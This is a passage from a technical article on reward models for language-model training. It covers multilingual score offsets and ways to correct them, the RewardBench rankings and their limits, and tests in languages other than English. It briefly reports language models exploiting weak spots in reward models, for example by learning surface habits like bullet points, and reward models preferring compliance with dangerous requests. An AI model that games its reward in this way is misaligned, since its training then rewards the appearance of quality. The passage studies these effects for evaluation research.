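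If uncertainty raises scores, it should also do so within a single language, so that more surprising English answers, for example, score higher. This held fairly well for reasoning but often failed for chat. For the same Skywork model on hard chat, the relationship was significantly negative in 16 languages and significantly positive in none. This test is less clean than the comparison between translations, because total surprise grows with an answer's length. Still, the two tests together make it unlikely that uncertainty accounts for the whole shift. It may not cause any of it, since Zhou and colleagues did not change a model's uncertainty to see whether its scores changed too.

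### Correcting scores after training

The simplest correction is to normalise each model's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This puts different models on a similar scale, and Zhou and colleagues did it before averaging their reward models. But it applies the same formula to every language. In the invented example, the English scores of 2 and −1 become −0.34 and −1.37, and the Ukrainian scores of 7 and 4 become 1.37 and 0.34. The worse Ukrainian answer still scores higher than the better English one. The normalised scores also depend on which answers were used to calculate the mean and standard deviation, so two models' normalised scores are comparable only if both models scored the same answers.

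Normalising each language separately works better. Subtracting the English mean of 0.5 and the Ukrainian mean of 5.5 leaves scores of 1.5 and −1.5 in both languages. This is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each language. Zhou and colleagues tried it on the four reward models, and the average gap in acceptance rates fell from 33.4 to 11.6 points. They also report that it removed all the variation between the languages' average scores, which subtracting each language's average does by definition. They seem to have calculated the averages on the same items they tested, so the gap would probably be somewhat wider on new text.

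Part of the gap remains because languages differ in the spread of their scores as well as in their average. Some items also score unusually high or low in particular languages, which accounts for about 19% of the remaining variation in scores. A single constant per language cannot correct either problem.

This method also needs the same content in every language. If a developer calculated the averages from ordinary Maltese and English answers, and the Maltese ones were worse, the correction would hide the difference in quality. M-REWARDBENCH has parallel text, but not for most of the EU's official languages. Thresholds per language depend on identifying the language correctly, and the software that does this can make mistakes when a text mixes languages.

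The developer can instead correct each prompt separately. A language model writes several reference answers to the prompt, and the developer subtracts their average score from the score of the answer under test. This cancels c(x) exactly, whatever its source. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried it in English on 378 HelpSteer prompts, each with four answers that people had rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. For each of six reward models, they kept the 30% of answers with the highest scores. Before the correction, these answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting the average score of twelve reference answers lowered the average rating of the selected answers for every model, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. A Skywork model had the largest drop and ended up only about 0.1 points above random selection. Two recent closed models used as judges, Claude Sonnet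 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also did worse.

The correction failed because it removed useful information along with the arbitrary offset. Some prompts in HelpSteer had better answers than others, and the raw scores partly reflected this. After the correction, the selection included more answers from prompts whose answers were all mediocre.

This experiment does not cover offsets between languages, and removing them may lose less useful information. But if the reference answers came from a language model that writes poor Maltese, ordinary Maltese answers would look good by comparison.

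### Fixing the zero during training

Developers can also train the model to have a common zero. Eisenstein and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for each preference pair:

penalty = η × (r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))²

Here η is a small positive number. The scores sum to 1 for the invented English pair and 11 for the Ukrainian pair, so the penalties are η and 121η. If the difference between the scores stays the same, both pairs reach the lowest penalty at 1.5 and −1.5. The model can lower the penalty without changing the Bradley–Terry loss, because the penalty depends only on the sum of the scores and the loss only on their difference. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library describes the penalty as an optional setting that is off by default, so training a reward model with the standard settings applies no centring.

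The penalty has a similar drawback to reference answers, because it centres each pair's scores on zero whether both responses are excellent or both are terrible. It also acts only on the prompts in the training data, so training only on English pairs would set a zero point for English scores, but Ukrainian scores could still drift. Eisenstein and colleagues designed the penalty for combining reward models and tested it on English tasks.

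Human ratings carry more information than pairwise preferences because a rating of 4 is meant to mean the same thing for every prompt. Adding a constant c(x) to a prompt's scores makes them fit the ratings worse, so c(x) is no longer arbitrary. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small Qwen3 models on rated answers to 5,239 prompts. One version learned both the differences within each prompt and the prompt's average rating, and another learned only the differences. At 1.7 billion parameters, the first version selected answers rated 0.118 points higher when filtering across new prompts, although its pairwise accuracy was slightly lower (75.3% against 76.1%). The gain is modest, but a developer choosing by pairwise accuracy would have picked the worse filter.

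Training on ratings in one language does not set the zero point of a reward model's scores in other languages. URM, one of the reward models Zhou and colleagues tested, was trained on ratings rather than pairs and still scored Greek responses well above English ones on hard chat. Raters in different countries may also use the same scale differently, and a model trained on their ratings would learn those differences.

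Another approach is to let annotators reject every answer. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) treats "none of these" as one more option, with a fixed score of zero. The probability of choosing answer i is then e^(R_i) / (1 + Σ e^(R_j)), where R is the score, the sum covers all the answers and the 1 represents rejecting them all. An answer with a score above zero is acceptable. With scores of 2 and −1, the model predicts that annotators will reject both answers about 11% of the time. With 7 and 4, the figure is below 0.1%. How often annotators reject both answers can therefore show which scores are right. Ordinary preference pairs cannot show this, because the two scores differ by 3 in both cases.

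Rho and Lee tested this on generated film reviews, a narrow task in one language, where it let through 70% fewer unacceptable answers than ordinary best-of-n selection. Zero also marks what is acceptable for a given prompt, and people may expect more of a factual answer than of a poem, so two positive scores for different prompts still do not show which answer is better. To use the method across languages, a developer would need annotators in each language with similar standards. Some of the data may already exist. Rho and Lee point out that annotators for an earlier NVIDIA dataset could mark both answers as invalid, but its developers discarded those cases.

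Annotators could also compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't limit comparisons to a single prompt, and argues that answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which makes the labels more reliable. For such a pair the loss contains c(x₁) − c(x₂), so the offsets no longer cancel. If enough comparisons link the prompts, only one constant for the whole model remains free. But people may not have a sensible opinion on whether a recipe is better than a proof. Bilingual annotators would find it easier to compare an English answer with a Ukrainian answer to the same question, and their choices would link the two languages directly.

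Zhou and colleagues recommend addressing the shift during training, for example with preference data balanced across languages. Balanced data might improve the rankings, but with the plain Bradley–Terry loss it would not guarantee the same zero point in every language. A million Ukrainian pairs fit equally well whether their scores centre on 0 or on 5. To fix the zero point, the developer would also need a centring penalty, ratings, a reject option or comparisons between languages.

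### Which uses survive

Comparing answers to one prompt in one language survives completely, while other uses depend on how far they go beyond that.

| Use | Effect of the missing common zero |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several answers to one prompt, all in one language | None |
| Counting how often one language model beats another on the same prompts in the same language | None |
| Reinforcement learning that compares each response with the average for its prompt | None while the responses are in one language |
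| Choosing among answers to one prompt in different languages | c(x) cancels, but the language of the response can still sway the score |
| Filtering answers to many prompts in one language | Some errors, though raw scores beat random selection in English |
| Applying one threshold to several languages | Unreliable without correction |
| Comparing average scores between languages | Unreliable without correction |
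| Taking the median or minimum of several reward models | Unreliable unless their scores share a centre |

Comparing scores only among answers to the same prompt can still go wrong. The reward model may rank answers badly in the language concerned, and best-of-n selection keeps the top answer even when all of them are poor. In Rho and Lee's experiment, the number of unacceptable answers that ordinary best-of-n selection let through more than doubled as n rose from 1 to 32. EuroLLM's developers therefore could not tell from the winning score whether the best answer to an Estonian prompt was good enough to train on.

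Using a single cut-off for all languages to discard the weakest winning answers would probably have kept too many answers in the languages the reward model knew least. Keeping the same share of answers in each language would avoid this without any parallel text. But it would keep the same share of Maltese answers as English ones even if far fewer of the Maltese answers were good, so someone who reads Maltese would have to check a sample.

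## What benchmark rankings of reward models show

Reward models score answers on different scales, but a benchmark can still compare their choices. It gives every model the same prompts and answers and counts how often each model scores the best answer highest. It compares each model's scores only across answers to the same prompt, so the models don't need a common zero. EuroLLM's developers could have looked up Skywork's model in such a ranking before they used it, though it is less clear how much they would have learned.

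### How RewardBench and RewardBench 2 work

The best-known ranking is *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It uses preference pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that people can check. In a coding item, for example, the chosen answer is a working program and the rejected one contains a bug. The main part has 2,985 pairs: 358 in chat, 456 in hard chat, 740 in safety and 1,431 in reasoning. A reward model that scored answers at random would rank the chosen answer higher 50% of the time.

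Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder successor with 1,865 items. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots that nobody had released before, whereas most earlier benchmarks reused prompts from tests of language models. In five of the six categories, each item has one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct answer above all three. A random scorer is equally likely to put any of the four on top, so the chance level falls to 25%. (It is not ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%, because the correct answer's score enters all three comparisons.)

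The stricter rule also lowers the scores of good models. Suppose a reward model rates the correct answer above each of the three wrong ones 90% of the time. If its failures all fall on the same prompts, it scores 90%. If they all fall on different prompts, each wrong answer makes it fail a separate 10% of prompts, and it scores 70%. Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, partly because of the counting rule rather than harder questions.

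The five categories with four answers per question cover factuality, precise instructions (such as "Answer without the letter u"), mathematics, safety, and focus, which tests whether an answer addresses the question. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on Ties if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

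### The leading scores

Malik and colleagues measured the scores in this table themselves. The last column recalculates the average without Ties.

| Reward model | Average of six categories | Average without Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 84.7 |
| LMUnit, Qwen2.5 72B (Contextual AI) | 82.1 | 80.5 |
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B (Contextual AI) | 80.5 | 78.5 |
| PGRM (Databricks) | 80.0 | 78.2 |
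| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a generative judge (Google) | 79.5 | 79.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.4 | 79.5 |

Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, which EuroLLM's developers used, scores 75.8 in its first version and 75.3 in its second. The table predates current language models, which might do better as judges than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

Some scores come from developers instead. In *Building a Strong Japanese Reward Model on PLaMo*, Yang reports 82.6 for a 72-billion-parameter NVIDIA model and 80.9 for a 31-billion-parameter model from Yang's own company, Preferred Networks. Developers have an interest in the result, but they have little room to make mistakes or favour their own models, because there is essentially one way to run an ordinary reward model. Skywork measured 78.2 for its Qwen3-based 8B model, almost the same as the 78.4 that Ai2 measured.

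Small gaps between the leading models are weak evidence that one is better. With this many items, the top score has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 points either way, and the runner-up is 2 points behind. Scores for single categories are noisier. The precise instructions category has only 160 items, so a score of 40% there could easily be 8 points too high or too low.

### Why published scores are hard to compare

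Top scores on the original RewardBench soon neared the maximum. ArmoRM, the model that labelled most of Skywork's first dataset, led the 2024 paper's table with 89.0. By October of that year, Skywork's 27B model had reached 93.8, and an unreleased version had scored 96.8. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the unreleased version's score reflected better judgement or overfitting.

Other benchmarks suggest that much of this progress was narrow. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared 31 open reward models and found that gains on RewardBench from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently carry over to newer tests. In its results, ArmoRM and a small second-generation Skywork model score almost the same on RewardBench (90.4 and 90.3), but their averages over seven benchmarks are 67.4 and 75.2.

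A model's benchmark score also depends on how the categories are averaged. ArmoRM scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3 in RewardBench's four main categories, which average 90.8, the figure Liu and colleagues give. Lambert and colleagues add a fifth category of older test sets at half weight. ArmoRM scored 74.3 there, which lowers its average to 89.0. Both averages are defensible, but mixing them in one ranking would introduce an error of nearly 2 points.

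RewardBench 2 gives its six categories equal weight, although Ties has 102 items and Focus has 495, so each Ties item counts almost five times as much as a Focus item. Without Ties, Skywork's Qwen3-based model rises from sixth place in the table to third. For a developer who mainly wants to filter answers for factual accuracy, the Factuality column is a better guide than the average with or without Ties.

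Even a single category's score can average out opposite results. On RewardBench's safety items, UltraRM-13B averaged 54.3, close to chance, because it usually scored compliance above refusal whether or not the request was dangerous. It scored the refusal higher for only 18% of dangerous requests, and the helpful answer higher for 95% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

The wording of the instructions also affects how well generative judges perform. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) gave judges pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly 68% of the time with one prompt template and 59% with another, which moved it from second to joint twelfth of 16 entries. The same change lowered its score by only 2 points when the task was to predict human preferences.

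Malik and colleagues had every judge pick the best of the four answers under one template and grade each answer separately from 1 to 10 under another, then reported the judge's higher benchmark score. This is reasonable when nobody knows which template is best, but it gives judges two attempts and an ordinary reward model only one.

Researchers also change the benchmark but keep its name. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops Ties and sets aside 500 of the other 1,763 items to develop its method. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns the items into pairs, which raises the chance level to 50%. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scores 85.3 on this version, so comparing it with the table above would make it seem to beat every reward model that Ai2 tested.

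### Overlap between training and test data

Skywork's first dataset is the best-documented case of overlap. Liu and colleagues report that 5,402 of its training prompts matched 673 prompts in RewardBench. Removing 4,957 pairs left 445 matching training prompts, which still matched 460 RewardBench prompts. The clean-up therefore removed over 90% of the matching training prompts but cleared only about a third of the affected RewardBench prompts.

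The overlap doesn't seem to have raised the scores much. After retraining on the cleaned data, Skywork's 27B model rose from 93.8 to 94.3 on RewardBench and its 8B model from 92.5 to 93.1. On RewardBench 2, whose prompts were new, the 27B model fell by 0.5 points and the 8B model by 1.3. These changes are all small enough to be noise. A shared prompt also helps a model less than a shared answer, since the training pair may compare quite different responses. But 460 test prompts were still affected after the cleaning, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the overlap.

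A reward model can have an advantage on a benchmark even if it was not trained on any of the benchmark's items. UltraRM-13B and another reward model, PairRM, both did well in RewardBench's fifth category. Lambert and colleagues note that both had trained on the training portions of datasets whose test portions appear in that category.

Developers can also tune their models to a benchmark by choosing whatever data or settings raise the score. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed more closely for reward models they had trained themselves than for other developers' models. They suggest that some developers had fitted their models to the first version. RewardBench 2 is also public, so its scores will probably become less informative in the same way.

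### Whether accuracy predicts the results of training

Benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model does best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues had an early version of Ai2's language model Tülu 3 8B write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, and had 113 reward models each pick the best one. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The researchers chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones gave too many correct answers for the pick to matter. The correlation may be lower when developers select among the answers of strong models, as EuroLLM's did.

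Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The researchers trained the same early Tülu model with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the Tülu model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows six of the runs. The best-of-16 results come from a different set of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

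| Reward model's base model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Tülu | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Early Tülu | Tülu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Early Tülu | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Early Tülu | Tülu, with labels deliberately reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Early Tülu | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

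Training with very bad reward models harmed the language model. But among the reward models built on Tülu and trained partly on Tülu data, all those that scored about 50 or higher on the benchmark led to much the same result. The highest-scoring of the 17 reward models, which was based on Llama, also made the best selections, yet training with it barely improved the language model. Two other Llama-based models also did poorly.

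These three did not match the model being trained. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu descend from the same Llama base model, so even a difference in later training seems to be enough to worsen results. Preference data had a smaller effect, though reward models trained only on Skywork's pairs, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, also fell behind. Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama runs with another setting and the gap remained, but they did not establish its cause. They tested only one language model, one algorithm, and reward models that split text into tokens the same way as Tülu.

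They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own language model, instead of downloading the finished reward model. The recipe includes the preference data, and Skywork does not appear to have published the 26 million pairs behind the top model in their ranking.

Frick and colleagues had already found in 2024 that a high rank on RewardBench could be misleading. They used each of nine popular reward models to choose training pairs for a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They then collected 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two unnamed models. Both Skywork reward models were near the top of RewardBench at the time, but the copies trained with them rated 1176 and 1173, no better than the original Llama model at 1178. The best copy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, reached 1216. Across the nine reward models,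 higher RewardBench scores were correlated with lower Arena ratings.

The same researchers found a correlation of 0.77 between these ratings and accuracy on their own benchmark, which uses votes from Chatbot Arena. This is less impressive than it looks, because the sample of nine models gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers chose the best of many measures. Voters on the same site also supplied both the benchmark and the outcome. A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the result better than its average did, which may be a more useful finding. The researchers suggest that a language model in training can exploit any weak spot.

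These results are compatible. Benchmarks reliably identify bad reward models, so a sample that includes some very bad ones will show a high correlation. They are much worse at ordering the good ones, which is what most people use a ranking for.

Two more studies suggest that benchmark scores can be poor predictors of how well a reward model works in practice. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that accuracy counts all mistakes equally although some do no harm in reinforcement learning. For example, misranking two answers that the language model would hardly ever write has little effect on its training. Weighting mistakes by their harm usually improved the correlation with training results, but the correlation could still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. It predicted results better than two rival benchmarks,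 but its rank correlation was only 0.26 with results from best-of-n selection and 0.37 with those from PPO.

Lai and colleagues compared two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored almost the same on three benchmarks. They used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but performance on separate tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B.

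To find out why, they had Gemini 3 Pro write reference reasons for each correct choice and compared the judges' reasons with these. On RewardBench 2, 37% of RRM-32B's correct choices had reasons that did not match the references, such as preferring a sympathetic answer for its bullet points, compared with 20% for Qwen3-14B. A language model trained with such a judge could learn to add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic. The explanation is plausible, but Qwen3-14B is also closely related to the model being trained. That similarity, which mattered in Ai2's experiments, may account for part of the difference. The method is also limited to judges that write out their reasons.

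### Equal accuracy with different answers

Model multiplicity occurs when several models are equally accurate but disagree on individual cases. If two reward models both have 90% pairwise accuracy on a benchmark, their scores don't show whether they make exactly the same mistakes or entirely different ones, in which case they would disagree on 20% of the pairs.

Two of Ai2's reward models, one built on the early Tülu model and the other on Qwen 2.5 7B, each average 68.2 on RewardBench 2. The Qwen-based model scores 10 points higher on mathematics, but 7 points lower on safety and 8 points lower on focus. These differences imply that, excluding Ties, there are at least about 110 items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The true number is probably much higher, because opposite mistakes within a category cancel out in its score.

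One reason for such disagreements is that the data often doesn't show why an answer is better. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two answers about mitochondria, where the correct one is also shorter. A reward model that has learned to reward correctness and one that has learned to reward brevity will both score that answer higher, but they will disagree when the correct answer is the longer one.

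Huo and colleagues trained small classifiers on the hidden states of reward models to test whether these contain information about six qualities, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. The classifiers for UltraRM-13B reached 91% for coherence but 55% for harmlessness, which had only two labels. Results on these tests correlated strongly with the outcome of PPO. The tests show what information a reward model holds, but not necessarily how much that information contributes to the score.

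Disagreement between reward models can also be useful. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trained groups of eight reward models from the same Llama model and had them rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed clearly, partly because each new model was trained to make up for the errors of the earlier ones. Together, the models predicted the split in people's votes better than any single model that always picks one side.

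For a developer who uses only one reward model, the choice between two equally accurate ones matters more than the ranking suggests, because they would select different training answers and a language model would learn different habits from them. Developers can compare the two by running both on their own prompts and having people judge a sample of the cases where the models disagree, since the cases where they agree cannot show which is better.

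### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires testing all the reward models on the same items in the same format, with the same rule for combining categories. Comparing base models or training methods also requires the same training data, and one dataset may not be enough. When Malik and colleagues trained on Skywork's pairs, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct beat one based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct by 6 points. When they added the Tülu pairs, the Qwen-based model came out half a point ahead.

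Generative judges need a template that the evaluator fixes in advance and publishes. Using several templates and reporting all the results is better still, because a difference that disappears when the wording changes is weak evidence about the judges.

Benchmark items should be new to every model. When developers withhold their training data, evaluators can write new items or, as Lambert describes, slightly alter existing ones and check whether scores drop. Frick and colleagues' benchmark can draw on new votes at any time. *RMGAP* (2026) rewords prompts and measures whether a reward model still ranks the answers in the same order. Some models do not, even when they identify the best answer. A lower score after rewording may therefore mean that the model is sensitive to wording, rather than that it memorised the test.

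A ranking should come with confidence intervals, preferably for the differences between models. All the models answer the same items, so the difference between two models' scores depends only on the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose there are 100 such items among the 1,763 in RewardBench 2 outside Ties, and the first model gets 60 of them right and the second gets the other 40. The first model then leads by 1.1 percentage points. But 100 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 6% of the time, so this lead could be luck.

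## How accurately reward models judge languages other than English

The rankings in the previous section rest almost entirely on English tests, so EuroLLM's developers could not have used them to tell whether a reward model could recognise the better of two Estonian answers. Researchers have built several tests for other languages, including three that complement each other. M-REWARDBENCH is translated from an English test, MM-Eval includes errors that arise only in multilingual text, and CheemsBench uses people's rankings of answers to Chinese prompts.

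### RewardBench in 23 languages

Gureja and colleagues made M-REWARDBENCH by translating RewardBench with Google Translate. They removed items with several translation errors and items that make sense only in English, such as a request for two words that rhyme with "moon". They also removed coding tasks that translate badly, such as questions about Excel functions. This left 2,869 preference pairs in each language. A separate part of the benchmark has 800 pairs of translations between English and either German or Chinese, which human translators had rated.

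Other papers disagree about how the benchmark was translated. *MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) classes it as fully machine-translated, while *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls its translations "expert-verified". The benchmark's own paper supports a description between these two. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish judged a sample of pairs and at first agreed with the original labels on 80% to 87% of them. After the team refined the data, agreement rose to between 94% and 98%.

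Part of that rise came from the researchers discussing disagreements with the annotators and updating the labels to match the purpose of the items. Most of the disagreements concerned safety items where an annotator had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The check is good evidence that the labels remained valid after translation into three languages, but the paper gives no such figures for the other 20.

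### Where models lost accuracy in 2024

The first results are now out of date, but they show which models and languages had the largest drops in accuracy. Generative judges scored 3% lower on average than in English, and 6% lower at worst. Reward models with a scoring layer and implicit reward models both scored more than 8% lower on average and about 13% lower at worst. The table shows the change from English in percentage points for three of the ten best models and the average for all ten.

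| Model | Type | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Generative judge | −1.6 | −3.6 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| URM, Llama 3.1 8B | Scoring layer | −20.8 | −8.0 | −3.4 | −6.6 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | Implicit | −20.4 | −2.3 | −11.5 | +1.0 |
| Average of the top ten | | −6.2 | −5.6 | −6.0 | −2.3 |

Accuracy fell least on reasoning, probably because its items consist of code and mathematics, and a program is the same whether the request for it is in English or Korean. URM and the Tülu model lost the most accuracy on ordinary chat, the easiest category in English.

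Accuracy averaged over all 23 models is about 70% in Portuguese, Spanish and French, but only 64% to 65% in Persian, Hebrew, Hindi and Greek. Gureja and colleagues found that models did better in languages with more available text, in the Latin and Cyrillic scripts, and in the Indo-European and Sino-Tibetan families. These factors overlap too much to separate, and the benchmark includes only one Sino-Tibetan language, Chinese, and one Turkic language, Turkish.

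The amount of text available in each language probably doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy. The benchmark puts Hindi and Persian in the same resource class as Dutch, and above Indonesian, yet the models averaged about 69% in Indonesian. Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet, so script may matter as much as the amount of text, at least for models of that generation.

Some of the lost accuracy was due to the translations rather than the models. The researchers made a second version of the benchmark with NLLB 3.3B, an open translation model from Meta. Ten models scored 1% to 3% higher on the Google Translate version, which is the better translation. Google Translate also makes mistakes, so a model that judges Hebrew well could still lose points because of bad Hebrew in the test. The researchers did not try human translations, which would show how large this effect is.

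### How far the gap has closed

Models have improved a lot on this test since 2024. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averages 88.2% over the 23 languages. The best model with a scoring layer in 2024, URM, also had 8 billion parameters and averaged 76.2%. The top score for a generative judge has risen from 83.5% (GPT-4 Turbo) to 90.8% (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model). But newer models are not always better. Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, scores 78.9%, below GPT-4 Turbo.

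Accuracy has risen in English as well as in other languages, so higher accuracy in other languages does not by itself mean a smaller gap. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran several generative judges on the English and translated versions of the test. Qwen3-8B scored 88.8% in English and averaged 86.1% in the other languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88.8% and 88.1%. The best existing multilingual judge they tried, Nemotron-Multi-49B, scored 89.7% and 88.8%. The gap for judges like these is now about one to three points.

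Skywork's reward model is still noticeably more accurate in some languages than in others. It averages 90.7% in German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese, which implies an average of about 87.3% in the other 17 languages. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a generative judge, averages 91.3% and 90.6% on the same two groups. Generative judges were also more consistent across languages in 2024, although Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is newer than Skywork's model and over four times as large.

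Some of the progress on M-REWARDBENCH may be narrow, as it seems to have been on the English RewardBench, because most of its items are the same.

### Failures that a translated test can hide

A reward model that doesn't detect accidental language switching could select for training a response that answers a Maltese prompt in fluent Maltese for two sentences and then switches to Italian. M-REWARDBENCH would be unlikely to reveal this weakness, because both answers in each pair are translated in full and neither switches language by accident.

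Translated versions of RewardBench also fail to test register and idiom, for a similar reason. In many languages a writer has to choose between formal and familiar ways of addressing the reader, and the wrong choice could ruin a good answer to a pensioner's question about benefits. English has no such distinction, so RewardBench has no pairs that test it, and translation doesn't create any. Machine translation may also flatten the style of both answers in the same way. If a reward model favours text that reads like a translation, the effect largely cancels out because both answers are translations.

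The filtering made the test more reliable but narrower. The team removed questions about English rhymes and grammar but did not add questions about, for example, Turkish rhymes or Polish grammar. The remaining topics are still ones that mattered to people writing prompts in English, and the labels still reflect what English-speaking annotators, or the makers of English tests, considered a good answer. Whether people elsewhere would agree depends partly on culture.

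Translated tests have one important advantage over tests built from native material. Their content is the same in every language, so a lower score in Hebrew than in Spanish cannot be due to harder questions.

### What MM-Eval adds

Son and colleagues built MM-Eval from native and translated material. Its main test has 4,981 preference pairs in 18 languages, though no part of it covers all 18. Another set covers 122 languages and measures how consistently a model scores the same content.

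| Part | Languages | Pairs | Where the text comes from | Failure it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11 | 1,970 | Translated mathematics problems, with solutions that Qwen2.5 72B wrote in the same language | Missing a mistake in a solution |
| Chat | 7 | 444 | Conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked | Misjudging what people prefer |
| Linguistics | 6 | 450 | Word lists from annotators with training in linguistics or language teaching | Ignorance of rhymes, homophones or alphabetical order |
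| Language hallucination | 7 | 1,203 | Answers by GPT-4o, and copies into which it inserted foreign words; native speakers checked both | Overlooking unwanted language switching |
| Safety | 10 | 914 | Machine-translated requests and harmful answers, with refusals that GPT-4o mini wrote | Preferring a harmful answer to a refusal |

In the original results, only two of 12 models scored above 70%: an early version of GPT-4 and Skywork's first-generation model with 8 billion parameters. Accuracy in low-resource languages was 12.8% lower than in English on linguistics and 18.4% lower on safety.

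Reasoning showed the opposite pattern, which illustrates a problem with using generated answers in a test. Qwen2.5 wrote the answers, and its mistakes are convincing in languages it handles well but often obvious in its weaker ones. The task therefore gets easier as Qwen2.5 gets worse at the language, so a high reasoning score in Swahili would not show that a reward model handles Swahili well.

Newer judges score much higher, but not on every part of the tests. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested mR3-Qwen3-8B, a generative judge trained for many languages. It scored 88.6% on M-REWARDBENCH and 85.3% on MM-Eval, but only 67.3% on the pairs that test for unwanted language switching. No other existing model in their comparison scored above 70.1% on those pairs, although a 70-billion-parameter judge called Self-Taught Evaluator had already scored 97.6% on them in 2024. Developers seem to have improved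 what the better-known tests measure and largely neglected language switching.

Differences between languages are also larger on MM-Eval than on M-REWARDBENCH. The same mR3 judge scores 89.5% in English, 77.5% in Swahili and 75.8% in Telugu on MM-Eval, while its lowest score on M-REWARDBENCH is 86.6%, in Persian. The comparison is rough because M-REWARDBENCH doesn't include Swahili or Telugu, and the mix of tasks in MM-Eval varies by language. Still, it suggests that an average over 23 fairly well-resourced languages is a poor guide to accuracy in other languages.

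The 122-language set consists of reading-comprehension exercises, along with copies made incoherent by mixing up their passages, questions and answers. In languages with less available text, models tend to score the good exercises lower and the incoherent ones higher, so the scores appear to be compressed and not only shifted. The judge model Prometheus 2 gave one exercise 5 out of 5 in English, with feedback that described the question as clear. It gave the Malayalam version 1, with feedback that the question had nothing to do with the passage.

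Son and colleagues also tested whether their benchmark, MM-Eval, predicts how well a reward model selects answers. A small Qwen model wrote 32 answers to each question in a multilingual set of competition mathematics problems, and five reward models each picked the best. MM-Eval scores explained 85% of the variation in the results, while RewardBench and M-REWARDBENCH scores explained almost none. But with only five reward models, the 95% confidence interval for MM-Eval's correlation runs from about 0.2 to nearly 1. Mathematics also makes up 40% of MM-Eval's pairs, which gives it an advantage in predicting success at mathematics. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against relying on translated tests alone than for relying on MM-Eval.

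### Chinese answers ranked by people

*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) goes further in using native material, but only in Chinese. Its test, CheemsBench, has 1,146 prompts from public Chinese datasets and 1,346 instructions from real users. For each prompt, annotators compared five answers from a range of language models, in five overlapping groups of three. When the comparisons formed a loop, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, an algorithm merged those answers into a tie, which left a consistent partial ranking.

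CheemsBench's annotators threw out answers that were largely gibberish but kept those with minor language switching that didn't obscure the meaning. The benchmark therefore contains some of the switching that language models produce on their own, whereas MM-Eval inserts it deliberately.

The best public model on CheemsBench was the first version of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model, which EuroLLM's developers may have used. It scored 93.8% on RewardBench, but on CheemsBench it ranked 75.4% of pairs correctly for the public prompts and 74.8% for the users' instructions. It ordered all the answers to a prompt correctly less than a third of the time.

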